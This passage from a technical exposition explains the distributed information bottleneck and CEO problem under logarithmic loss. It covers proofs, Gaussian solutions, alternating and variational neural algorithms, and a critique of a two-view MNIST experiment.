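The proof that nothing outside the region is achievable comes from the CEO problem, which Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan introduced. In this problem, a chief executive wants to know something that no one in the firm observes directly, and relies on short reports from agents who have each seen a noisy version of it. Under logarithmic loss, the executive answers with a probability distribution, and a loss of D corresponds to a relevance of H(Y) − D, as it does for one encoder. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi use this correspondence to derive their region from the one Courtade and Weissman found for the CEO problem.

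Let Jₖ be the message that encoder k sends about a block of n samples, and let S be any subset of the encoders. The argument has four steps.

1. The encoders in S send nΣRₖ bits. This is at least the information that their messages give about their observations when the decoder already has the other messages.
2. That information has two parts. The first is what the messages add about the targets, I(Yⁿ;J of S|J of the others). The second is what they contain about the noise. Because the observations are independent given Y, the noise part is simply the sum of I(Xₖⁿ;Jₖ|Yⁿ) over the encoders in S.
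3. The first part equals H(Yⁿ|J of the others) − H(Yⁿ|all J). Under logarithmic loss, the total loss nD is at least H(Yⁿ|all J), so the first part is at least H(Yⁿ|J of the others) − nD.
4. The chain rule splits these block quantities into sums over single samples. For sample i, let Uₖ be the message Jₖ together with encoder k's earlier observations, and let T be the targets of all the other samples. The samples are independent, so T is independent of sample i, as a schedule must be.

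Averaging over the samples gives

ΣRₖ ≥ ΣI(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y,T) + H(Y|U of the others,T) − D,

and substituting D = H(Y) − Δ gives the inequality of the region.

Logarithmic loss makes the problem solvable because of step 3. A decoder that outputs the true conditional distribution has a loss of exactly H(Y|U₁,U₂,T), the same kind of entropy that appears in the lower bound, so the best code can match the bound. With most other losses, it may not. For example, a bound on entropy does not determine the error rate when the executive must name a single value and is penalized only for wrong guesses. A remaining uncertainty of 0.469 bits could mean 90% confidence about every patient, with 10% of guesses wrong, or certainty about 53% of patients and a coin toss for the rest, with 23% wrong.

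Squared error on Gaussian data is an exception, since entropy also limits how small the squared error can be. Oohama, and independently Prabhakaran, Tse and Ramchandran, solved the Gaussian CEO problem with squared error before anyone solved the CEO problem with logarithmic loss.

The theory for logarithmic loss still gives some information about other losses. If d(y,z) is the penalty for guessing z when the truth is y, a decoder can turn its guess z into a distribution proportional to 2^(−d(y,z)), to which the theory applies. Courtade and Weissman use this to show that quantising and binning gets within 0.161 of the best possible error rate for each source when the decoder must reproduce two binary sources. The guarantee is weak, because guessing without any data already achieves an error rate of at most 0.5.

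### What fails when observations share their noise

Step 2 requires conditional independence, and without it the formula for the region can be badly wrong. For example, with the same two clinics, the third party could be an auditor who wants to know only whether their results disagree. The target is then 1 when they disagree, which happens for 18% of patients, and its entropy is 0.680 bits. Given the target, each result determines the other, so the results are not conditionally independent.

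The formula subtracts this shared bit twice. For full relevance it gives a sum complexity of 2.680 bits, although the clinics could send both raw results in 2 bits. Quantising and binning takes 1.680 bits, because any description that lets the decoder detect every disagreement has to determine both results.

A code by Körner and Marton needs only 1.360 bits in total per pair of results. Each clinic multiplies its string of n results by the same binary matrix, modulo 2, and sends the product. The matrix has slightly more than 0.680n rows. Adding the two messages modulo 2 gives the matrix times the string of disagreements. Disagreements are rare enough for the decoder to reconstruct that string without recovering either clinic's results. No code can do better here, since each clinic would have to send 0.680 bits per result even if the auditor already had the other's results. The method depends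 on both encoders using the same linear function, a structure that random bins lack.

Wagner and Anantharam observe that quantising and binning is optimal in a long list of solved special cases, with this one exception. They take this as a hint that the general problem may have no "single-letter" solution, meaning a formula in the variables of one sample rather than of a whole block.

Enlarging the target to include all the observations always makes them conditionally independent given the target. Wagner and Anantharam point out that this turns any such problem with a single limit on distortion into a CEO problem. The theorem still does not apply, because the auditor's loss concerns only one part of the enlarged target and so is not the logarithmic loss for the whole of it. Step 3 then fails instead of step 2. The theorem requires the observations to be conditionally independent given the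 same variable that the logarithmic loss is measured on.

### Two correlated sources without a hidden target

In the simplest case, the target is the pair of observations itself, Y = (X₁,X₂), and the two may be correlated in any way. Each observation is then a function of the target, so the encoders use no bits to describe noise, and the region is that of Slepian and Wolf with every lower limit reduced by the permitted loss D. If the clinics' third party wants both results and accepts a joint loss of 0.2 bits, each clinic must send at least 0.480 bits and the two together at least 1.480. Courtade and Wesel (2011) first proved this result in *Multiterminal Source Coding with an Entropy-Based Distortion Measure*, and the later CEO theorem includes it as a special case.

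A harder version limits the loss on each source separately, to at most D₁ on X₁ and at most D₂ on X₂. Courtade and Weissman solved this too, for any two correlated sources with finitely many values. The Berger–Tung conditions on R₁ and R₂ again describe the achievable region, together with D₁ ≥ H(X₁|U₁,U₂,T) and D₂ ≥ H(X₂|U₁,U₂,T).

The proof introduces a hidden target. A biased coin selects source 1 with probability t and source 2 otherwise, and the target consists of the selected source's value and a label identifying that source. Given the target, one of the two observations is fixed, so the observations are conditionally independent and the CEO theorem applies. For each t, the theorem yields encoders that meet the weighted limit tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂, though they may exceed one of the two separate limits. As t increases from 0 to 1, the weight shifts from the second limit to the first. A continuity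 argument then shows that switching between two of these solutions can satisfy both limits.

The result does not extend to three sources. The third source could be the disagreement between the first two, with no bits given to its encoder and the decoder required to reproduce only that source. This is the auditor's problem again, for which quantising and binning is not optimal. The CEO theorem, however, holds for any number of encoders.

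The general problem, with a hidden target and observations that share noise, appears still to be open in late 2026. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi called it a long-standing open problem in 2018. They mention several photographs of one object from different angles as data that may break the assumption. Their algorithms still run on such data, but the two numbers they produce can no longer be interpreted as relevance and complexity. In the auditor's example, the formula gives nearly twice the necessary complexity.

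### Two related problems

An earlier paper, *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013; first published in 2001), also extends the bottleneck to several representations, but it presents a method for clustering data rather than a theory of communication. The user draws two Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One network specifies which variables each representation compresses, and the other specifies what the representations should predict. For each network, the method adds up the mutual information between every variable and its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. It then minimises the first sum minus β times the second.

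This covers many arrangements besides separate encoders. One groups documents by their words and words by their documents at the same time. Another looks for several independent groupings of the same tissue samples, such as healthy versus tumour and epithelial versus muscle.

Applied to the two clinics, the method minimises

I(X₁;U₁) + I(X₂;U₂) − β I(U₁,U₂;Y).

The complexity term is not reduced by correlation between the descriptions. The complexity of sending both results in full is 2 bits, although a code with binning needs only 1.680 bits. Friedman and colleagues make no claim about coding rates, so they do not need to assume that the observations are independent given the target.

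Another variant lets the encoders communicate. In *Collaborative Information Bottleneck*, Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2016) let two encoders exchange messages that the decoder also receives. In a single round, encoder 1 sends a message and encoder 2 replies. They find the exact region for one round when the observations are independent given the target, and also when the first observation is related to the target only through the second. The latter might happen when sensor 2 is much closer than sensor 1 to the event that both are measuring.

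In the first case, encoder 2 can adapt its description to encoder 1's message. It can also use its full observation to decode that message, which reduces the lower limit on R₁ from I(X₁;U₁|U₂) to I(X₁;U₁|X₂). The resulting region always contains the one without communication, but it need not extend beyond it everywhere. If the two clinics send their results in full, U₂ equals X₂ and the limits stay at 0.680, 0.680 and 1.680 bits.

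For more than one round, Vera and colleagues give inner and outer bounds that do not generally match. They solve a version without a separate decoder, in which each of the two encoders must gain information about its own hidden variable. This solution holds for any number of rounds and any joint distribution over finitely many values, without assuming conditional independence.

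## Computing the region for several encoders

The region for K encoders has K + 1 dimensions, and each choice of encoders comes with 2^K inequalities, so the full region is laborious to compute. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi reduce it to a curve by limiting only the sum complexity R = R₁ + … + R_K, which can be split among the encoders in any way. This suits a system whose encoders share one link or one storage budget. They find points on the curve with an extension of the single-encoder loop. Everything below assumes, as the region theorem does, that the observations are independent given the target.

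### Relevance at a given sum complexity

For a given sum complexity R, the greatest relevance is

Δ(R) = max min{ I(Y;all U), R − Σ I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y) },

where the maximum is over the encoders p(uₖ|xₖ) and "all U" means U₁, …, U_K together. The two terms are the limits that the region theorem sets when S contains no encoders and when it contains all of them.

The other inequalities drop out. With two encoders, the region also requires Δ ≤ R₁ − I(X₁;U₁|Y) + I(Y;U₂) and the mirror image of this. Adding the two gives

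2Δ ≤ R − I(X₁;U₁|Y) − I(X₂;U₂|Y) + I(Y;U₁) + I(Y;U₂).

Because the observations are independent given Y, I(Y;U₁,U₂) is at most I(Y;U₁) + I(Y;U₂). The two conditions in the formula for Δ(R) therefore imply this one, and some split of R satisfies all three.

If the two clinics in the previous section send their results in full, the two terms are equal at R = 1.680, the sum complexity calculated in that section. Since the encoders can alternate between two settings on an agreed schedule, the final curve is the upper concave envelope of Δ(R).

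### The cost

A maximum of a minimum is awkward to optimise. However, Δ is at most each of the two terms, so for any s ≥ 0

(1 + s)Δ ≤ I(Y;all U) + s[R − Σ I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y)].

For fixed R, the only part that depends on the encoders is

I(Y;all U) − s Σ I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y).

The multiplier s is thus a price: the relevance one gives up to avoid sending a bit of noise. Substituting I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y) = I(Xₖ;Uₖ) − H(Y) + H(Y|Uₖ) turns the expression into a constant, (1 + sK)H(Y), plus

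−H(Y|all U) − s Σ [H(Y|Uₖ) + I(Xₖ;Uₖ)],

which is the cost that Estella Aguerri and Zaidi maximise. The encoders that maximise it give a point on the curve, with Δ = I(Y;all U) and R = Δ + Σ I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y).

With one encoder, the score is I(Y;U) − s[I(X;U) − I(Y;U)]. Maximising it is the same as minimising

I(X;U) − [(1 + s)/s] I(U;Y),

so the ordinary multiplier is β = (1 + s)/s. A price of s = 0.45, for example, corresponds to β = 3.22. As s falls from infinity to zero, β rises from 1 to infinity, so no choice of s wastes a run on a β below 1. For any number of encoders, the slope of the curve at the solution is s/(1 + s). A sweep over s therefore has the same weakness as a sweep over β, because it skips the interior of any straight stretch.

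### The alternating algorithm

The cost contains the distributions p(y|uₖ), p(y|all U) and p(uₖ), all of which change whenever an encoder changes. As in the single-encoder loop, the remedy is to replace them with free distributions q and optimise those too. The score becomes

E log q(y|all u) + s Σ [E log q(y|uₖ) − E D(p(uₖ|xₖ)‖q(uₖ))].

This is a variational bound on the original cost: it is never higher, and it is equal when every q is exact. The program then runs as follows:

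1. Choose s and the number of codewords for each encoder, and fill every p(uₖ|xₖ) with random probabilities.
2. Compute p(uₖ|y) = Σ p(xₖ|y) p(uₖ|xₖ), summed over xₖ. From it, compute q(uₖ) = Σ p(y) p(uₖ|y) and q(y|uₖ) = p(y) p(uₖ|y)/q(uₖ).
3. Compute q(y|all u) by multiplying p(y) by every p(uₖ|y) and normalising over y.
4. Update one encoder: p(uₖ|xₖ) ← q(uₖ) exp[−ψ(uₖ,xₖ)] / Z(xₖ), where Z(xₖ) makes the probabilities sum to one.
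5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each encoder in turn until nothing changes, then record Δ and R.

The exponent in step 4 is

ψ(uₖ,xₖ) = D(p(y|xₖ)‖q(y|uₖ)) + (1/s) E D(p(y|u of the others,xₖ)‖q(y|u of the others,uₖ)),

with both divergences in nats. The average is over the descriptions that the other encoders are likely to send when encoder k observes xₖ. With a single encoder there are no others, the two divergences are equal, and ψ is (1 + 1/s) = β times the usual one. Step 4 is then exactly the update from 1999. Readers who program from the 2017 paper by Estella Aguerri and Zaidi should note that its normalising sum mistakenly runs over observations instead of codewords.

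Updating the encoders one at a time is safer than updating them all at once. Step 4 finds the best choice for encoder k with the others held fixed, so the score cannot fall, which is not guaranteed when the encoders are updated simultaneously. The score is in general concave only in each encoder separately, because E log q(y|all u) contains products of different encoders' probabilities, although both papers describe it as concave in the encoders jointly.

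Step 3 limits the number of encoders because the table q(y|all u) needs an entry for every combination of codewords. Ten encoders with four codewords each require about a million entries per target value.

### What the second divergence does

The first divergence compares the predictions of the target from xₖ alone and from uₖ alone. The second compares these predictions when the other descriptions are also available. If those descriptions nearly determine the target, the second divergence is small whichever codeword encoder k sends. The encoder then keeps less detail that duplicates the other descriptions.

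In the two-clinic example with s = 0.45, each clinic starts by flipping 1% of its results before sending them. The first update raises clinic 1's flip rate to 3.1%, and after more rounds both rates converge to 3.6%. The relevance is then 0.660 bits at a sum complexity of 1.322 bits.

At that solution, sending the wrong codeword instead of the right one raises the first divergence by 1.53 nats and the second by 0.79, which becomes 1.76 after division by s. The total of 3.29 nats gives odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the right codeword, which corresponds to the flip rate of 3.6%. If clinic 2 sent nothing, the second divergence would also rise by 1.53 nats, or 3.40 after division by s. Clinic 1 would then report more faithfully, and its flip rate would settle at 0.4%.

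### Why the printed starting point fails

In both papers, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi start their discrete algorithm with every codeword equally likely for every observation. This is a fixed point, an instance of the collapse already described for the single-encoder loop. The updates never separate the codewords, so the program returns zero relevance and zero complexity at every s.

This is consistent with their convergence theorem, which guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, because the uniform encoder is a stationary point. Uğur, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi (2017), in *A Generalization of Blahut-Arimoto Algorithm to Compute Rate-Distortion Regions*, use a random start for an earlier two-encoder algorithm, and the same start works here.

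Every encoder must start with random probabilities. If clinic 2 starts uniform and clinic 1 does not, clinic 2's messages never carry any information. At s = 0.45 the program then converges to 0.522 bits of relevance at 0.964 bits of complexity. Its score, relevance minus s times the noise, is 0.322, compared with 0.362 when both clinics contribute. This failure is harder to notice than the one that occurs when every encoder starts uniform, because the output looks plausible.

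As with one encoder, an empty result can also be correct. Because the ratio of relevance to complexity is at most 0.64, a single clinic must send at least 0.5625 bits of noise per bit of relevance. Two clinics together cannot do better, because their joint relevance is at most the sum of their separate ones. The best solution is therefore to send nothing when s is above 1/0.5625 ≈ 1.78, which corresponds to β = 1.5625, the threshold for one clinic.

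### Setting a separate price for each encoder

Sometimes each encoder has its own link, and the split matters. The 2017 algorithm of Uğur and colleagues handles this for two encoders by minimising

H(Y|U₁,U₂) + s₁ I(X₁;U₁|U₂) + s₂ I(X₂;U₂).

The information terms are the complexities at one corner of the region, where the decoder recovers encoder 2's description first and uses it to recover encoder 1's from a shorter message. Swapping the encoders gives the other corner. The region is the convex hull of the points found with the two orders, and the weights on the two complexities control how the bits are divided between the encoders. If both weights equal s/(1 + s), the information terms add up to the sum complexity and the problem reduces to the earlier one.

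The same paper adapts the method to a decoder that must reproduce both observations, with a separate limit on each loss. This requires a third parameter to weight one loss against the other.

*Vector Gaussian CEO Problem Under Logarithmic Loss and Applications* (Uğur, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi, 2018) shows that s₁ never needs to exceed 1, because above that value encoder 1 can send nothing with no loss. The paper also tests the algorithm on two binary observations with 1% errors. The resulting curve matched one that Courtade and Weissman had found by exhaustive search. Such checks are useful because the algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, and few discrete problems with several encoders have a known answer.

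### Gaussian observations

For Gaussian data the answer is known. Let the target Y be a Gaussian vector, scaled so that its covariance is the identity, and let encoder k observe Xₖ = HₖY + Nₖ. The noise vectors are independent, and Σₖ is the covariance of Nₖ. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi prove that a tuple is achievable exactly when some matrices Ωₖ, with 0 ⪯ Ωₖ ⪯ Σₖ⁻¹, satisfy

Δ ≤ Σ [Rₖ + ½ log|I − ΩₖΣₖ|] + ½ log|I + Σ HₖᵀΩₖHₖ|

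for every subset S of the encoders. The first sum runs over S, the second over the encoders outside it, and the bars denote determinants. The ordering ⪯ means that the difference between the two matrices has no negative eigenvalues. The papers treat complex-valued data, for which the factors of ½ disappear.

The matrix Ωₖ measures how precisely description k reports HₖY. It is zero if the encoder sends nothing, and Σₖ⁻¹, the precision of the observation itself, if the encoder sends everything. In between, the encoder sends Uₖ = Xₖ + Zₖ, where Zₖ is Gaussian noise with covariance

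Ωₖ⁻¹ − Σₖ.

The papers misprint this covariance as Σₖ^½(Ωₖ − I)Σₖ^½. With unit noise and Ω = 0.5, the printed formula gives a variance of −0.5, while the correct value is 2 − 1 = 1. The 2017 paper writes the result with a rescaled matrix, and its only error there is a missing inverse. Neither error affects the formula for the region.

No encoder does better than a Gaussian one. For an arbitrary encoder, we can define Ωₖ so that the error covariance when Xₖ is estimated from Y and Uₖ equals Σₖ − ΣₖΩₖΣₖ. A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given covariance, so the encoder sends at least −½ log|I − ΩₖΣₖ| bits describing noise. An inequality based on Fisher information limits the relevance of any group of descriptions to ½ log|I + Σ HₖᵀΩₖHₖ|. Gaussian encoders with the same Ωₖ attain both bounds, so replacing the original encoders with Gaussian ones never reduces what the inequalities allow.

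The same argument removes the schedule T. Both log-determinants are concave functions of the matrices, so using the average matrices all the time allows at least as much relevance as switching between several sets. Uğur and colleagues still let the encoders share time when proving that quantising and binning with Gaussian descriptions reaches the whole region, because at some points that the inequalities allow, the decoder receives too few bits to recover every description.

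Concavity also makes the computation reliable. For a given s, one maximises

½ log|I + Σ HₖᵀΩₖHₖ| + (s/2) Σ log|I − ΩₖΣₖ|,

with both sums over all encoders. This is a convex optimisation problem in the usual sense, with a concave objective and a convex set of allowed matrices, so standard software finds the global optimum. The discrete problem has no such formulation, and even with one encoder it is NP-hard.

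If the decoder outputs a point estimate instead of a distribution, and the limit applies to its full matrix of squared errors, the vector problem remains unsolved in general. The bounding technique that works for logarithmic loss usually doesn't give a tight bound in this case. Uğur and colleagues solve the version that limits only the determinant of the error matrix. For Gaussian errors, the logarithm of that determinant equals the entropy up to constants, so this version has the same solution as the logarithmic-loss problem.

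### Two sensors

Suppose Y is a single Gaussian number with variance 1 and each of two sensors observes Xₖ = √3·Y + Nₖ, with unit noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is 3, as in the earlier single-encoder example. By symmetry and concavity the best Ω is the same for both sensors, which gives

Δ = ½ log(1 + 6Ω) and R = Δ − log(1 − Ω).

At Ω = 0.5, each sensor adds noise of variance 1 to its reading. The relevance is ½ log 4 = 1 bit, and the descriptions contain another bit of noise in total, so the sum complexity is 2 bits. A single sensor would need unlimited bits to reach that relevance.

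Without binning, each description requires I(Xₖ;Uₖ) = ½ log 5 = 1.161 bits, or 2.322 for the pair. Binning saves the 0.322 bits of information that the descriptions share, which reduces the total to 2 bits. If one sensor sends its full 1.161 bits, the other needs only 0.839, so the corner points are (0.839, 1.161) and its mirror image. Any split of the 2 bits between these points also works.

The centralised bound is the relevance that one encoder could reach if it received both observations and could use the whole sum complexity. That encoder would average the two readings, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio to 6, and then compress the average. It reaches 1.174 bits of relevance with 2 bits of complexity, and 1.404 with unlimited complexity. The 1.404-bit limit also applies to the separate sensors. The next table compares the alternatives.

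| Ω | β | Sum complexity | One sensor alone | Two separate sensors | Centralised bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.491 | 0.334 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 0.25 | 2.11 | 1.076 | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.787 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 2.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 1.174 |
| 0.75 | 8.33 | 3.230 | 0.976 | 1.230 | 1.356 |
| 0.9 | 22.3 | 4.661 | 0.997 | 1.339 | 1.397 |

At very low complexity, two sensors are hardly better than one. Both curves start with a slope of 0.75, whereas the centralised bound starts with a slope of 6/7, or about 0.857. At high complexity, the separate sensors approach the limit more slowly than the central encoder. Each further bit of sum complexity halves their shortfall but cuts the central encoder's to about a quarter, because the separate sensors must refine two readings while the central encoder refines only the average.

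With K sensors of the same quality, a relevance of 1 bit takes 1 − (K/2) log(1 − 1/K) bits in total. This falls from 2 bits for two sensors to 1.76 for ten, and approaches 1.72 as K grows. A central encoder with unlimited readings could determine Y exactly and would need only 1 bit. The other 0.72 bits describe the noise in individual sensors' readings, which no sensor can separate from Y on its own.

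If the sensors differ in quality, the worse one should send nothing at first. Suppose the second signal-to-noise ratio is 1 instead of 3. The second sensor should then start sending only when Ω₁ reaches 2/3, by which point the first sensor is already using 1.585 bits. From there, a little more precision from the second sensor adds as much relevance per bit as a little more from the first.

### A decoder with its own observation

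In many systems the decoder also has its own observation, X₀. Uğur and colleagues treat X₀ as the observation of one more encoder with unlimited complexity, and add it to the target that the auxiliary decoder must estimate. The discrete theorem then carries over. The observations must now be independent given Y and X₀ together, so the encoders' noise may be correlated as long as X₀ accounts for the correlation.

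For Gaussian data with independent noise, the only change to the region is an extra term H₀ᵀΣ₀⁻¹H₀ inside the second determinant. Suppose the decoder in the two-sensor example has a third reading of the same quality. That reading alone provides 1 bit of relevance. With Ω = 0.5, the sensors' descriptions raise the relevance to ½ log 7 = 1.404 bits. They require a rate of 1.404 bits instead of 2, because the decoder's own reading helps it find their codewords within the bins.

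Uğur and colleagues also show that telling the encoders the value of X₀ would not enlarge the Gaussian region, but it would enlarge the region in their discrete example. There, a label takes one of the values 0 to 3, and the decoder knows whether it is odd or even. Each encoder sees the correct label three quarters of the time and otherwise sees it with 1 added, modulo 4. An observation and the parity together always determine the label, so an encoder that knew the parity could tell the decoder the label with 1 bit. Without the parity, an encoder working alone would have to convey its observation completely, which takes 1.811 bits even with binning.

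If the decoder guesses at random from its predicted distribution, its error rate is at most 1 − e^(−D), where D is the logarithmic loss in nats. In the same example, when the two clinics report in full, D is 0.179 and the bound is 16%. The decoder's actual error rate is 11%, and always choosing the more likely answer lowers it to 10%.

### Checking the algorithm on Gaussian data

For Gaussian data the alternating algorithm needs no tables. If each description is AₖXₖ plus Gaussian noise Zₖ, the update in step 4 produces another description of the same form, so the program stores only the matrices Aₖ and the noise covariances. In the scalar case the new noise variance is given by

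1/Var(Zₖ) = (1 + 1/s)/Var(Uₖ|Y) − (1/s)/Var(Uₖ|U of the others).

The two-sensor solution is a convenient test for a program. Ω = 0.5 corresponds to s = 0.375, and the variances on the right are 2 and 3.2. The formula gives 1.833 − 0.833 = 1, which is the value already in use, and the update for Aₖ also returns 1. A program that starts at this solution and moves away from it has an error. Starting with Aₖ = 0 would fail for the same reason as the uniform start, and the Gaussian versions in the papers start at random.

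Estella Aguerri and Zaidi tested the algorithm on a one-dimensional target and two encoders with three-dimensional observations. They estimated the covariances from 30,000 training samples and ran the updates for values of s up to 10. The resulting points lie on the theoretical curve. The experiment is a better check of the updates than of learning from data, because the program correctly assumed Gaussian data and had to estimate the covariance of only seven variables. In a larger example with side information, Uğur and colleagues compared the algorithm with a convex solver, which is guaranteed to find the optimum, and the two curves agreed.

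Estella Aguerri and Zaidi (2017) plot another case, with a four-dimensional target and two observations of two dimensions each. The separate encoders come close to the centralised bound there, particularly at low sum complexity, partly because both curves start at zero.

The plotted curve also has a discontinuity, which the paper attributes to a change in the number of dimensions that the encoders use. But the exact curve is continuous, because for each s > 0 the concave objective has only one maximum, which moves continuously with s. A new dimension therefore enters gradually, as it does with one encoder. A gap in a computed Gaussian curve indicates that the values of s were too far apart or that a run stopped too early, and the convex solver can fill it in.

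## Training separate neural encoders for one target

The alternating algorithm in the previous section needs the joint distribution of the data, and its joint decoder needs a table entry for every combination of codewords. For photographs or radio signals, nobody has the distribution and the table would be far too large. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi therefore replace the tables with neural networks, as the variational method does for a single encoder. Each of the K encoders is a network that sees only its own observation. The loss to minimise is

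−E log q(y|u₁,…,u_K) + s Σ [−E log q(y|uₖ) + E D(p(uₖ|xₖ)‖r(uₖ))].

The first term is the logarithmic loss of a joint decoder that receives all the descriptions. For each encoder, the sum adds the loss of a separate decoder that receives only uₖ and the divergence of the encoder's output from a simple prior r. As before, the multiplier s sets the penalty for each bit of noise sent.

### Why each encoder has its own decoder

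The per-encoder decoders help to measure how much of each description is irrelevant to the target, and they are not used in the final prediction. The exact objective penalizes these irrelevant bits through I(Xₖ;Uₖ|Y), which equals I(Xₖ;Uₖ) − I(Uₖ;Y). The divergence gives an upper bound on the first term, and the per-encoder decoder's loss gives a lower bound on the second. With only one encoder, the extra decoder would duplicate the joint decoder, and removing it would only rescale the multiplier.

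With two encoders it makes a real difference. If the observations are independent given the target, the exact version of the cost amounts to maximising

(1 + s) I(Y;U₁,U₂) − s [I(X₁;U₁) + I(X₂;U₂) − I(U₁;U₂)].

The bracket is the sum complexity after binning, which avoids double-counting information that the encoders' descriptions share. Without the per-encoder decoders, the term I(U₁;U₂) disappears and the shared information is counted twice.

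For the two clinics from the earlier sections, the best solution under the full objective at s = 0.45 uses both, each flipping 3.6% of its results. The matching weight on complexity in the simpler objective is s/(1 + s) = 0.31. With that weight, one clinic reporting alone scores 0.222, while two equally accurate reports score at most 0.189. The best solution therefore uses only one clinic, although both are equally good. The weight must fall to about 0.23 before using both clinics scores higher.

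The simpler loss is still in use. *MvHo-IB* (Zhang et al., 2025) diagnoses brain disorders from scans with two encoders, one for interactions between pairs of brain regions and one for interactions among three. Its loss penalizes each encoder's complexity separately but has no per-encoder relevance term.

### One training step

Suppose every encoder is Gaussian and every prior is a standard Gaussian. One step then goes as follows:

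1. Draw a batch of samples, each with all K observations and the target.
2. Run each encoder on its own xₖ to get a mean and a standard deviation, and add random noise to produce uₖ.
3. Run each per-encoder decoder on its own uₖ and record −ln q(y|uₖ).
4. Run the joint decoder on all the descriptions side by side and record −ln q(y|u₁,…,u_K).
5. Compute each encoder's divergence from its prior with the Gaussian formula.
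6. Combine the terms with the multiplier s, average over the batch, and update all the networks by gradient descent.

Each encoder's divergence and individual loss affect only that encoder. The joint decoder's loss affects every encoder, and its gradient for one encoder depends on what the others sent, so the encoders learn during training to divide the relevant information among themselves, even though they do not communicate afterwards. The method therefore needs training data in which all the observations of each sample are matched. The joint decoder's input grows linearly with the number of encoders, which avoids the exponential growth of the table.

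After training, the relevance estimate is H(Y) minus the joint decoder's loss. The sum complexity estimate starts with that relevance and adds, for each encoder, its divergence plus its own decoder's loss minus H(Y). With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. If two encoders have divergences of 6 and 5 bits, their own decoders have losses of 0.5 and 1 bit, and the joint decoder has a loss of 0.1 bits, then the relevance is 3.22 bits and the sum complexity is 9.08 bits, less than the 11 bits that the divergences add up to.

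As with one encoder, a poor decoder or an unsuitable prior only makes the estimated point worse than the one the encoders actually achieve. So if the observations are independent given the target, the estimated point lies inside the achievable region, provided the estimate averages over the whole population rather than the training set.

### Relevance above the theoretical limit

Estella Aguerri and Zaidi show how badly the estimates can fail on training data. They used Gaussian data, for which the exact limit is known. The target was two-dimensional, and each of the two encoders observed three numbers. They trained the networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 samples.

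With the two smaller training sets, the estimated relevance on training data exceeded the optimal curve. No encoder can achieve this, so the networks must have fitted chance patterns in the sample. On test data, relevance fell below the curve, and the drop was larger at high complexity. Test relevance was highest at low complexity, where the penalty limited how much the encoders could memorise. With 50,000 samples, the training and test results were closer. A gap to the optimal curve remained, which the paper suggests a more flexible family of encoders and decoders could reduce.

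Before using real data, one can check such a system by training the same networks on a similar number of Gaussian samples and plotting the training results against the exact curve. In the two-sensor example from the previous section, the limit is 1 bit of relevance at a sum complexity of 2 bits. A training estimate of 1.1 bits at that complexity would show overfitting, even though it is well below the 1.404 bits available at unlimited complexity.

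The check is much weaker for classification. When the observations determine the label, the limit at high complexity is H(Y). The estimate can never exceed H(Y), so a network that has memorised its training labels looks like one that has reached the optimum.

### Two views of a handwritten digit

The main test on real images uses MNIST, with two damaged views of each digit. For view 1, Estella Aguerri and Zaidi covered part of the image with a 25 by 25 pixel square, rotated at random by up to 45 degrees. This description is probably incomplete, because a centred square of that size would completely hide almost any MNIST digit.

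View 2 is another image of the same digit, picked at random, with noise between 0 and 3 added to every pixel and the result capped at 1. Since ink has a value near 1 and the background is 0, about two thirds of the background pixels end up as bright as full ink. The two views usually show different people's handwriting, so they are almost independent given the digit, as the theory requires.

The training set had 50,000 pairs and the test set 20,000. A standard convolutional network trained on one view at a time reached 92.3% accuracy on view 1 (92.1% in the paper's results table) and 79.68% on view 2. The variational networks used a 256-dimensional Gaussian representation per encoder, and the experiment covered 15 values of s between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. Because the descriptions are random, one can predict from a single draw of each description or average the predictions over many draws.

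| Method | Accuracy, one draw | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders, full cost | 96.16% | 97.24% |
| Separate encoders, no per-encoder decoders | 96.04% | 96.72% |
| One joint encoder | 96.01% | 96.68% |
| Deterministic network with dropout | 93.18% | 93.18% |

The three variational methods are clearly better than the deterministic network, by nearly three percentage points even with one draw. The differences among the three are much less certain. With one draw, the full method classifies 24 more of the 20,000 test images correctly than the version without per-encoder decoders, and with averaging it classifies 104 more. The choice of test images gives each accuracy a standard error of only about 0.12 percentage points, so it probably doesn't explain the 104-image gap by itself.

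A network's accuracy also varies with its random starting point, and Estella Aguerri and Zaidi report no variation across runs. They chose the value of s that gave the full method its best accuracy, and mention no validation set. Picking the best of 15 results on the test data tends to make a method look better than it is. They also seem to have drawn the view 2 images from all of MNIST before splitting the data. If so, in about half the test pairs, view 2 was made from an image also used for view 2 in training, though with different noise.

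The best multiplier, s of about 10⁻⁶, also seems too small to explain the half-point improvement in accuracy. At that value, a bit of loss at a per-encoder decoder counts only a millionth as much as a bit at the joint decoder. Such a small term might matter late in training, when the joint decoder's training loss has almost vanished. Repeating the experiment with several random starts would show whether the per-encoder decoders caused the improvement.

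### How separate encoders can beat a joint one

A joint encoder could compute what the separate encoders compute and send both descriptions, so its best possible performance, the centralised bound, is at least as high as anything they achieve. The accuracies in the table don't contradict this, because they come from networks of limited size, trained on a finite sample by a method that may not find the optimum.

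The joint encoder also had less capacity, because it had to compress both views into one 256-dimensional representation, while the separate encoders had 256 dimensions each. It used a single convolutional network for two images with very different kinds of damage. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi attribute the separate encoders' advantage to each encoder's ability to adapt to the statistics of its own view. A fairer comparison would give the joint design two convolutional branches and 512 dimensions.

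The joint encoder's theoretical advantage is also close to zero in this experiment. For views that are independent given the digit,

p(y|x₁,x₂) ∝ p(y|x₁) p(y|x₂) / p(y).

Each encoder could send its own ten class probabilities, and the decoder could combine them without losing any relevance. Encoding both views together only saves bits, which the objective barely penalizes at s = 10⁻⁶. A joint encoder also has to learn from the data that the views don't interact, whereas the separate design has this built in. With limited samples, this benefit of separate encoders could easily outweigh the joint encoder's theoretical advantage.

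### Views that share more than the target

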